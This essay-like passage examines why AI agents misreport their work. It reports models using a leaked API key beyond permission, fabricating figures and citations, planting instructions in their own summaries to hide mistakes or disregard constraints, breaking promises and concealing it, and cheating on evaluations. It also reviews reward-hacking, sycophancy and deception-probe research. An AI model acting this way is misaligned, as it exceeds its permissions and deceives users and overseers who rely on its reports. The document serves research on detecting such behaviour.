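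On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents and a framework for reporting others. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes an internal model that could not find some earnings figures. It searched public code for leaked API keys (passwords that let one program use another), found one and used it without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* adds that the figures were for a county in California and that the model presented the made-up figures as facts from a legitimate source.

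In another incident, a model had to name lakes larger than 5 million square metres and cite a web page. It found the right answers but could not provide the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. This is harder to catch than an ordinary overclaim, because a reader who checked the citation would have found a page that agreed with the report.

In two incidents, models added instructions to notes they wrote for their own later use. When a transcript grows too long, an agent can replace much of it with a summary and continue from there. The summary is then a kind of report to the agent's later steps, which no longer have the full record. Constantin reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without disclosing it. An unreleased model from the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to 27 summaries,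 and some of these instructions were to disregard its constraints.

OpenAI's framework also commits it to disclosing "behaviour that challenges a claim in a published safety assessment", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*. If OpenAI applies this rule consistently, readers will learn when its earlier reports were too favourable. But the company decides which incidents qualify, and six selected incidents cannot show how often its models invent data.

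Bad news is usually more credible than good news because the company seems to lose by publishing it. With AI, the loss is less certain. A story about a model that evades its restrictions also advertises how capable the model is, and candour can make a company look responsible, which the Hindustan Times article suggests was the aim of the disclosures. After an earlier disclosure about a misbehaving internal model, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI had kept the news off its official account because it feared this would look like self-promotion. OpenAI had also taken that model offline while it built new safeguards. Giving up the use of the model for a time is better evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously than the disclosure is.

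### What outsiders can check

OpenAI wrote in September that decisions about AI need evidence that "people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". Outsiders can already test released models. Smyth and colleagues, for example, ran the GPT and Claude agents in the same software that customers use. But most readers cannot repeat their exact tests, because the team has kept its test files private so that future models cannot train on them, and plans to share them only with vetted researchers.

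Developers sometimes let outside evaluators test a model before its release. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version of Opus 5 and published the institute's findings word for word. But the institute tested whether the model would sabotage safety research, not whether it reported its work accurately. It also warned that the model could tell the tests from real use when asked to, so good behaviour in the tests might not continue outside them.

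Outside evaluators can find cheating that makes their own results hard to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR thinks the rate of cheating depends partly on how testers word their instructions, so a different evaluator might measure a different rate.

All six of OpenAI's September incidents involved unreleased models or training runs, which outsiders normally cannot inspect. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar incidents the company missed or chose not to publish.

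Sometimes, though, agents leave evidence in public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, to which OpenAI's agents had written. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, which it released later that month. In one of the six incidents it then disclosed, models had used an internal software repository as a message board, so no outsider could have read the posts.

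## What takes the place of a career in an AI system?

In most of the human cases, a false report helped somebody keep a job, win a bonus or stay in favour with a leader. An AI agent that claims to have read 240 proofs after opening one gets none of these benefits. If its false reports are more than mistakes, something other than a career must encourage them, and the first place to look is the model's training.

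### The parts of a career

The closest thing a model has to pay is the score that a grader gives its outputs during reinforcement learning. Software uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so the model doesn't receive it as an employee receives a salary. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a system with a training cut-off stops learning this way once people start using it, while humans keep learning as they act. A Soviet director who padded his August figures could expect a bonus for them, but an AI agent that overclaims to a customer after its training has ended gets no score for it. If scores explain the overclaim, they are the scores given to its outputs during training.

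Developers test candidate models and release the ones that do well, which looks a little like promotion. A released model gets no better job, but its habits reach millions of people, while those of the rejected models disappear. Selection could therefore favour flattery or concealment even if no model wants to be selected. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that companies keep the training methods whose models behave well in ordinary use. This favours models that cheat in training, as long as the cheating does not spread to places where customers would notice it.

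A person's reputation follows them from one project to the next. When an AI agent misleads a customer, the damage falls mainly on its developer, which may lose the customer. The agent usually starts its next task with no record of the last one.

Fear of punishment is harder to rule out. A low score changes a model, and a capable model with its own aims might try to avoid being changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that seeks its grader's approval to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Such a model would be like an official who flatters his minister to keep his post. But the paper's experiments cannot distinguish it from a model that seeks approval for its own sake.

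Employees also remember how their boss took the last piece of bad news. Some AI assistants keep notes about their users and add them to later conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), tested how such notes affect candour. The researchers generated 3,298 messages from invented users, each making a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, and counted how often 14 models went along with a claim they should have challenged.

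Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The profiles described who the user was but not how the user had treated the model. They resemble the stray remark in Prendergast's model that helps the worker guess what the manager thinks.

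Finally, a human reporter can leave. The army colonel in Afghanistan was on his way home when he marked a unit up to green. An AI agent can't resign, but it can end a task by declaring it finished. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often did this just before it ran out of context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Opus 4.6 could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) and tended to stop between 500,000 and 700,000. He suggests that training may have rewarded finishing early or penalised attempts that ran out of context. He writes that the models behaved as if they were desperate to stop, although nothing in their wording sounded desperate.

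### Scores that favour bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training will teach a model to make claims it cannot support. In one of their tasks, a model must decide whether a short computer program is correct. If it answers that the program is faulty, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and the grader can run the program to confirm it. Tests cannot prove that a program has no faults, so the grader rewards the answer "correct" without checking it, even when the program is faulty and the answer is a bluff.

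Let b be the reward for a bluff, r the reward for a valid counterexample and p the chance that an attempt to find one succeeds. A bluff always receives b, and an attempt receives pr on average. The training method samples several of the model's answers to the same question, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a bluff pays 0.6, a valid counterexample pays 0.8 and attempts succeed 66 per cent of the time, which was the starting rate of one model in the study. An attempt is then worth 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.528. If the model answers eight times, with two bluffs and six attempts, the average score is

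(2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.528) / 8 = 0.546

The bluffs score 0.054 above the average and the attempts score 0.018 below it, so training makes bluffing more common. This happens even though the model was honest three times out of four and a successful attempt pays more than a bluff. A different mix of bluffs and attempts would change the size of the push but not its direction. Training favours honesty only when

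pr > b, or r > b/p = 0.6 / 0.66 ≈ 0.91

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on seven combinations of model and task. No run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer at most 20 per cent of the time when a bluff was possible.

The rule leaves out the programs that really are correct. For these, "correct" is the right answer, and each time training reinforces it, the model also becomes more likely to say it about faulty programs. Bottman and Oblomkov call this pull κ (kappa). With p now weighted towards the questions on which the model still gives both answers, a training step makes the model more honest only when

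pr/b > 1 + κ

The size of κ depends partly on how unsettled the model is about each kind of program. If it calls a fraction h of them faulty, the measure of this is h(1 − h), which is largest at one half. Suppose there are equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, the model calls half of each kind faulty, and whatever it learns about one kind carries over fully to the other. In the programming task κ is then 1, so an honest attempt has to be worth twice as much as a bluff. If the model learns to call only 5 per cent of the correct programs faulty, while staying undecided about the others, κ falls to

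(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.19

A grader that rewards honesty only slightly more than bluffing may make a model less honest before making it more honest. When an attempt earned 1.25 times as much reward as a bluff, two models trained on programs became almost completely dishonest and were still becoming more honest again when training ended.

The success rate p also changes, because a model can get better at finding evidence. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two graders that gave the same average reward at the start. The "checker" rewarded an honest answer only if the evidence was valid. The "lottery" ignored the evidence and rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability fixed at the model's original success rate, so getting better at finding evidence did not increase the model's reward.

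Most of these comparisons used logic puzzles, in which a bluff is a claim, without proof, that a conclusion follows from some facts. At the start of one set of runs, an attempt was worth 95 per cent as much as a bluff. All four runs with the checker became much less honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent honest as the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. All four runs with the lottery collapsed. Across nine such pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checker runs ended at least 60 per cent honest, and every lottery run collapsed. On the easier puzzles, a probe could still tell the true answers apart in collapsed models, so those models had not simply lost the information about which answers were true.

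Rewarding honesty far more caused a different problem. When an attempt earned three times the reward of a bluff, the two models trained on programs began to label correct programs as faulty. They recognised 80 and 74 per cent of the correct programs before training, but only 45 and 52 per cent afterwards.

Penalties can also distort answers without any fear of punishment. In a version with school mathematics problems, the model scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus λ (lambda) for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)λ on average, so "I don't know" scores better whenever λ is greater than p/(1 − p). The model could answer about 70 per cent of the problems correctly, so the threshold was about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about nine, it ended up answering almost nothing. An intelligence analyst who writes "may"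 to avoid an inquiry faces the same trade-off, but she can anticipate the inquiry.

These models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Bottman and Oblomkov trained them for no more than 200 steps on narrow tasks. Most of the thresholds they measured depend on one run on each side, and for programs they could only place the threshold between 0.95 and 2. A common variant of the training method also changes the threshold. They have not tested whether the rule holds for large models doing open-ended work.

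The arithmetic suggests how an agent could learn to write "all files reviewed". If the grader reads only the final report, the claim is rewarded whether or not it is true, while an honest attempt at the whole review may run out of time or expose mistakes. Greenblatt similarly thinks the main cause of what he saw is poor grading of work that is hard to check. The agents he used tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where they were more likely to fail visibly, and he guesses that training had rewarded them for skipping those parts without saying so.

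### Beliefs about the grader

A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, call this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developer intends will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore tested whether changing what models believed about the grader changed how they behaved.

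The researchers gave two copies of the same model further training on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to copy. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or realised it was being tested.

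The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. They did this with an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI model, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
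|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. In a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, the difference was also small for the early version and large for the late version.

The late version broke its promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewarded completion as it had before it saw any of the documents, so the belief didn't make it dishonest. The opposite belief nearly eliminated the broken promises.

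In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders would count a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeded. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and give an honest admission a failing grade. It promised never to use the tool, used it, and did not mention having used it.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 tests, the grader's influence grew between the early and late versions of o3, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leaders or an imaginary European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the result changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later model had only become better at absorbing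 documents or more obedient to authority in general. However, the growth was small or uncertain on some tests.

All of the o3 evidence comes from one training run. The extra training may have changed the models in unintended ways, and most of the tasks were short. The late version was not the o3 that OpenAI released, so its 87 per cent doesn't indicate how often a customer would have encountered a broken promise. The experiment still shows that training for capability can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts its grader will reward.

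### The user's approval

Some scores come directly or indirectly from people's opinions of a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the scores. The model is therefore in a similar position to the worker whose pay depends on his manager's opinion.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early argument that such training encourages flattery. *PARROT* (2025), a later test of how models respond to persuasion, summarises the study as finding that assistants slanted their feedback towards users' opinions, changed their answers when challenged and repeated users' mistakes. The models that supplied the scores also favoured answers that matched users' beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get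 Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues traced part of this to human choices in data from Anthropic, and that they found training a model to raise its predicted approval sometimes made it less truthful.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited three collections of human choices, including Anthropic's, and found a weaker preference for agreement than this history might suggest. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a difference of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from a public website where people compare chatbots, and only 1.5 points in a five-country collection that researchers had designed to study diverse values.

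Agreement is also often appropriate, since many users are right. The best test is which answer people prefer when the user is wrong. When users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but people in the five-country collection slightly preferred the less agreeable one. So people do not always reward flattery, and a developer can change what a model learns by changing which people it asks and what it asks them.

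A weak preference can still have a large effect, because training moves a model towards its highest-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that agreement with false claims increases when answers that agree are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a mistaken user, and 20 of them agree with him. If 4 of the 10 highest-scoring answers agree with him, training that favours the top answers can push the rate of agreement from 20 per cent towards 40. This could happen even if the other 16 agreeing answers were so poor that answers that agreed scored lower on average than those that didn't.

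The graders are often models, and they work from written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for apparently harmless values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model with instructions that favoured either a value or its opposite. For all 20 values, favouring the value produced more inappropriate agreement, by about 3 points on average. They had chosen these values because they expected this effect, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions.

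OpenAI has described how approval from real users helped make one of its models worse. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

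OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main source of scores, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment testing whether the flattery disappeared without the new scores.

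User approval, which had already shaped the model in training, also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Since the release decision relied on user approval, as training had, it could not correct the errors from training.

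Like yes men around a manager, models are also less likely to challenge a user who seems unwilling to hear disagreement. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models with no profile of the user wrongly went along with claims 34 per cent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and 14 per cent of the time when the user seemed open to it.

Most of this research concerns opinions and advice rather than reports on work. But users can judge a report only by what they know at the time. A user who reads that an agent has fixed a program may press thumbs-up before discovering that it hasn't, and training a model on that rating would reinforce the false claim.

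### Human reports in the training text

A model may also have learned from people how to report on its work. Humans wrote much of the text it learns from before reinforcement learning, including progress reports and announcements of finished work by people with careers to protect. A model that imitates them could reproduce the effects of their incentives without having those incentives itself.

OpenAI says it next trains its models on what it calls ideal responses, which come from people or from existing models. An ideal response to a request for work is probably a finished piece of work, so these examples may include few admissions that part of a job is unfinished. If the examples come from an older model, the new model could also pick up the older one's habits.

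This explanation is hard to test, because a model can produce the same report by imitating human writing or by learning what graders score highly. Greenblatt describes agents that present unfinished work with long lists of what they have done and rows of check marks. People write like that too, so the agents may be imitating them, but Greenblatt thinks the style looks designed to persuade a grader that the work is complete.

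In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared the two influences by teaching a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, a character and then rewarding it for acting against that character. They used invented documents, worked examples and scoring to teach it rules that included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming a test. To check whether the training had worked, they also taught it some arbitrary preferences, such as a liking for certain American cheeses, and the trained models almost always chose those cheeses.

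The researchers then rewarded these models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without the character training, gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent within 60 training steps. The models with a trained character had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the model without character training. In a separate experiment, they also learned to cheat on programming tasks when cheating was rewarded, even if the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules on other tasks. It made little difference whether their rules had come with reasons.

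The models kept some of their character after learning to cheat on programming tasks. They still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks unlike those in training. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included a claim that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34 per cent of its harmful answers after the same training. The models seem to have kept the rules but explained them away, as a person deceiving himself might.

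The experiment did not involve progress reports, and the taught character was much newer than anything a model absorbs from its original text. Still, the experiment suggests that scores can override a learned character when the two conflict. Imitation may matter most as a starting point. In Bottman and Oblomkov's account, training can only spread bluffing if the model already bluffs some of the time, because a group of eight honest attempts contains no bluff to reinforce. Human text could supply the first overclaims, and the scores would then determine whether they became more common.

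### Do models pursue reward?

Some employees pad reports because they want a bonus. Researchers disagree about whether a model can want a high score in a similar sense or only has habits that high scores have strengthened.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, argues that rewards shape an AI system's habits and don't usually become its goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers the reward without the completed task to the completed task without the reward. A reward optimizer rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward alone. Turner did not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce such agents. A reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded output, and it can do this even if the network has no notion of reward. The essay covers a family of training methods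 that includes close relatives of those now used on language models.

Some of the newer results fit this view well. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded their models too heavily for finding faults, the models started to report faults in correct programs, even though they got no reward for this because no valid counterexample existed. A model pursuing reward would have had no reason to do this. It looks more like a habit that spread from programs where it was rewarded to others where it was not. Greenblatt's suspicion about habits from training also fits, since he doubts that most of the overselling he saw came from a single goal of appearing successful.

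The behaviour of the late version of o3 is harder to explain as a set of fixed habits. When Højmark and colleagues changed only the beliefs they tried to give it about what its grader and OpenAI's leaders preferred, its rate of broken promises went from 9 to 87 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's accounts of its newer models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. In about 5 per cent of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled, a monitor found signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, although neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of a grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which suggests the representation had been helping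 it score well.

These findings do not refute Turner's account of how reward works. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can consistently earn high scores without thinking about reward. But paying attention to the grader is a habit that high scores can strengthen, and it is useful on almost any task with a grader. Training could at first reward many separate tricks and later reward a general policy of working out what the grader will score highly.

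Two models can also behave alike but differ in how much their beliefs about the grader affect them. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by altering the tests that checked their programs. On short programming tasks, learning to cheat increased the effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The second model still cheated, so much of its cheating may have been a narrower habit. The documents used in the study described OpenAI's grader and leaders, but the second model came from another company, which could also explain part of the difference.

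The distinction matters to a principal deciding when to trust a report. A model with a fixed habit of overclaiming should do so in tests as well as in use, so testers have a good chance of catching it. A model that adjusts its reports to suit its grader may report honestly when there are signs that somebody will check for honesty, and overclaim when it seems that only finished tasks will be counted. Its results in an honesty test would then be a poor guide to the honesty of its reports to a user who cannot check its work.

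## Does an AI system hold a private assessment that its report leaves out?

When an AI agent claims to have read files that it never opened, the transcript can prove the claim false, but it can't prove that the agent hid a doubt, because the agent may not have had one. Historians struggle to establish what Stalin's intelligence chief Golikov privately thought of the warnings he dismissed, but they can assume that he had some opinion of them. It is uncertain whether an AI agent has any private opinion of the work it reports on.

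### What would count as a private assessment?

An AI agent might open only seven of ten files and report "all ten reviewed". Its transcript contains the evidence that it skipped three, but the agent may not have drawn that conclusion. Similarly, a shopkeeper with a drawer full of receipts can work out whether she lost money last month, but until she adds them up, she has no conclusion to hide from her bank.

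The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann think experiments have to settle whether a language model keeps track of what is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rejected some critics' argument that a model cannot have beliefs because its training only teaches it to predict text. Keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict what people will write.

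*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for treating a pattern of activity inside a model as a belief. The pattern should be accurate, meaning that it usually matches the facts. It should be coherent, so that a model which represents all ten files as read does not also represent the eighth as unread. It should be uniform, working the same way for file reviews as for medicine or geography. Finally, the model should use the pattern, so that changing it changes what the model does.

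A report can hide a doubt only if the doubt also exists by the time the model writes the report. The agent that opened seven files could be in at least three different states. It may have a concealed belief, meaning that it represents the review as incomplete and acts on this in other ways, but leaves it out of the report. It may have unused information, which a researcher could extract from its internal activity but which does not affect how it writes the report. Or it may have no stable judgement, and would call the review complete or incomplete depending on how somebody asked.

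### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask the system whether it finished the work. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt writes that when he asked an agent "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically replied at once that it hadn't. He thinks this could mean that the model knew "at some level" that it was leaving work unfinished, but he finds it unclear whether that understanding was readily available to the model earlier.

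*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests in which models had to hack into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while keeping to certain rules. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

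These findings are compatible because the questions differed. Greenblatt's agents could answer by comparing their instructions with what they had done. AISI's models also had to recognise that an action broke the rules, and many of those that mentioned the action said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. A model told to hack one machine may not see why the machine next to it is off limits. The models and tasks also differed, and Greenblatt was describing his general experience rather than reporting a count.

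Even a quick and accurate admission doesn't show that the model had been keeping something back. The model works out its reply from the conversation so far and from its internal activity in processing that conversation. Greenblatt's question prompts it to compare the instructions with the work, possibly for the first time. Similarly, the shopkeeper could add up her receipts when the bank calls and truthfully report a loss she hadn't known about that morning.

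A researcher could test for private knowledge by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it the same question. If the other model finds the gap equally well, the agent needed no private knowledge to admit it. Binder, Chua and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own responses to various prompts, and a second model to predict the first one's responses. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had some information about itself that its outputs did not reveal. However, it did better only on simple tasks.

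A question can also produce a false admission, because it implies that something is missing and models often give way when users challenge them. Suppose an agent is asked about 100 unfinished jobs and 100 finished ones, and admits to a gap in 90 of the unfinished jobs and 60 of the finished ones. Only 90 of its 150 admissions, or 60 per cent, are true. To interpret the admissions that Greenblatt describes, one would also need to know how often the same agents admit to gaps in finished work.

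A model's written reasoning may be better evidence, because the model produces it before or during the action. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the actions that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether a step would be cheating and then took it. If that model later denied doing anything questionable, it would be a good candidate for a concealed belief. AISI presents its findings on reasoning and on later admissions separately, so they don't establish how often this happened.

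### What a probe can find

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. For example, a researcher could record a model's activations for many true and false statements, then find the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the two groups. Applying the same weights to the activations for a new statement gives that statement a score.

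Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the easier of their logic puzzles. They made each puzzle with an unprovable conclusion by changing one term in a puzzle whose conclusion was provable. Both puzzles had the same length and number of rules, so the probe could not use those features to tell them apart.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, kept it fixed, and then applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff in training. When given a random pair of puzzles, one provable and one unprovable, the probe scored the provable one higher 92 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. They conclude that a bluffing model "stops reporting the truth but still represents it".

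But training had shifted the scores. Suppose that before training the unprovable conclusions score about −4 and the provable ones about +4, so the probe's dividing line is at zero. If they score +1 and +6 after training, the probe still ranks them correctly, but both are above the line. In the experiment, the probe with its original dividing line classified between 55 and 98 per cent of the unprovable conclusions as provable, in agreement with the models' false answers.

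Someone who used this probe as a lie detector on a single answer would often have concluded that the model believed its own bluff. Setting the threshold correctly would require new puzzles whose answers the tester already knew. In models that ended training honest, including some that had bluffed temporarily, the original threshold was still 91 to 99.6 per cent accurate.

Even the probe's accurate ranking is weak evidence of a concealed belief. It shows only that a researcher can extract the difference between the two kinds of puzzle from the model's activity, and the model may not use that information. The result also comes from one small model and a single probe, which read the activity at one point in the text.

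### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier methods of reading truth from a model's activity with probes, and both failed in basic ways. A probe that classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true should classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. But probes that did well on ordinary statements did badly when the researchers added "not", so they must have learned something narrower than truth.

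Their other objection would apply even to a probe that handled negation perfectly. True statements have many other properties in common, such as being believed by most people and being more likely to appear in reference books. A probe could learn to detect one of these properties and get nearly every answer right without revealing anything about what the model accepts. One of the methods they tested is designed to avoid this by finding a property that a statement and its negation cannot both have, but "commonly believed" meets that requirement about as well as "true" does.

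Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, found that models' activations contain one pattern that marks truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe that used both patterns also worked on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by altering activations along a pattern associated with truth. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it suggests that the models use the pattern.

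However, these studies mostly used short factual sentences, such as which country a city is in. A model could have a reliable internal marker for geographical facts and nothing comparable for whether it has finished its own work. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study in which Taufeeque and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Probes trained on those tasks could separate cheating code from honest code, but probes for deception in general did much worse. If a concealed belief has to look the same across subjects, the weaker performance of the general probes is evidence against such a belief.

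### Belief, failed tool or coming claim?

In October 2026, Xu, Song and colleagues, in *MCAIR*, tested a probe on agents' reports about their own work. They used Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks, which had broken tools and missing files, and added similar tasks that agents could complete. Three small open models attempted the tasks, and people judged the reports on the impossible ones. The researchers removed the attempts they could not classify, which left 3,210 attempts.

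| Task and report | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Possible task, completed and reported as complete | 1,431 |
| Impossible task, failure or substitution admitted | 839 |
| Impossible task, report implied success | 940 |

The probe had to pick out the 940 false reports. Given a false report and a truthful one from tasks it had not seen, it scored the false one as riskier about 92 per cent of the time. The best AI judge, which read some or all of the transcript, did so about 84 per cent of the time. The probe's lead was smaller on a score out of 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, where it got 0.79 and the judge got 0.73.

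The probe could do well without detecting a belief. All the false reports came from impossible tasks, while 63 per cent of the truthful ones came from possible tasks. Suppose a probe could recognise an impossible task and nothing else. It would rank a false report correctly against every truthful report on a possible task, and would have to guess when the truthful report came from an impossible one. Its success rate would be

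0.63 + 0.37 × ½ ≈ 0.82

The impossible tasks also came in five kinds, and some produced many more false reports than others. When the download tool was broken, 72 per cent of reports were false, compared with 34 per cent when the right file was useless but a tempting one lay beside it. A probe that recognised the kind of task, and had learned how often each kind led to a false report, would succeed about 87 per cent of the time on the full set. It would do better than any of the AI judges without any information about what the agent did or concluded. Only the difference between this 87 per cent and the real probe's 92 per cent could be evidence that the real probe detects something more.

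The probe also seems to rely partly on the task. It combines the model's activity at the start, during the last few steps, and just before the agent writes its report. At the start, the agent has its instructions but has not done anything yet. Still, leaving out this stage made the probe worse for all three models, and for two of them it made the probe worse than leaving out the final stage did.

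In one attempt, the user asked for the proceedings of a physics conference held in 2033. Using activity from the agent's first step, before it had searched for anything, the probe rated the risk of a false report at more than 99.99 per cent. No tool had failed yet, so the probe cannot have detected a belief that one had. It may have detected an impossible request, or a kind of request for which this model usually invents an answer.

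At the end of an attempt, the model's activity may already reflect what it is about to write, so a probe that reads it could be predicting the words "the analysis is complete" rather than detecting any doubt about them. In the conference example, the probe's estimate fell to 27 per cent after a prompt told the agent to check its evidence. The task had not changed, so the probe was not responding only to the task. But the prompt also told the agent to report any failure honestly, which would have made a false claim less likely whether or not the agent had held a belief about its work.

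Xu and colleagues describe what they measure as a mismatch between the report and the record, and do not claim to detect intent. Their probe transferred poorly to some new tasks. When they trained it without web research tasks and then tested it on them, its ranking for one model was no better than chance. The ranking improved sharply after they added a few labelled examples.

A stricter experiment would compare agents about to make the same claim about the same task, some after a tool worked and others after it silently returned the wrong file. If a probe could tell the two groups apart from the model's internal activity, that activity would contain information about the failure before the model claimed success. Researchers could then alter the activity and see whether the report changed. If it didn't, the information was probably not affecting the report.

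### Answers with and without pressure

Another way to look for a private assessment is to ask a model about the same facts with and without a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 cases. In one, the model plays an assistant to the publicity team of the Fyre Festival, a 2017 music festival whose organiser went to prison for fraud, and somebody asks whether the organisers have deceived their customers. If the model denies the deception but acknowledges it when the researchers ask neutral questions without giving it a role, they count the denial as a lie.

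The benchmark compares the model's statement with the answer it gives when asked neutrally, so a factual mistake does not count as a lie. None of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, was honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. The remaining cases included evasions as well as lies. Larger models were more accurate about facts but not more honest.

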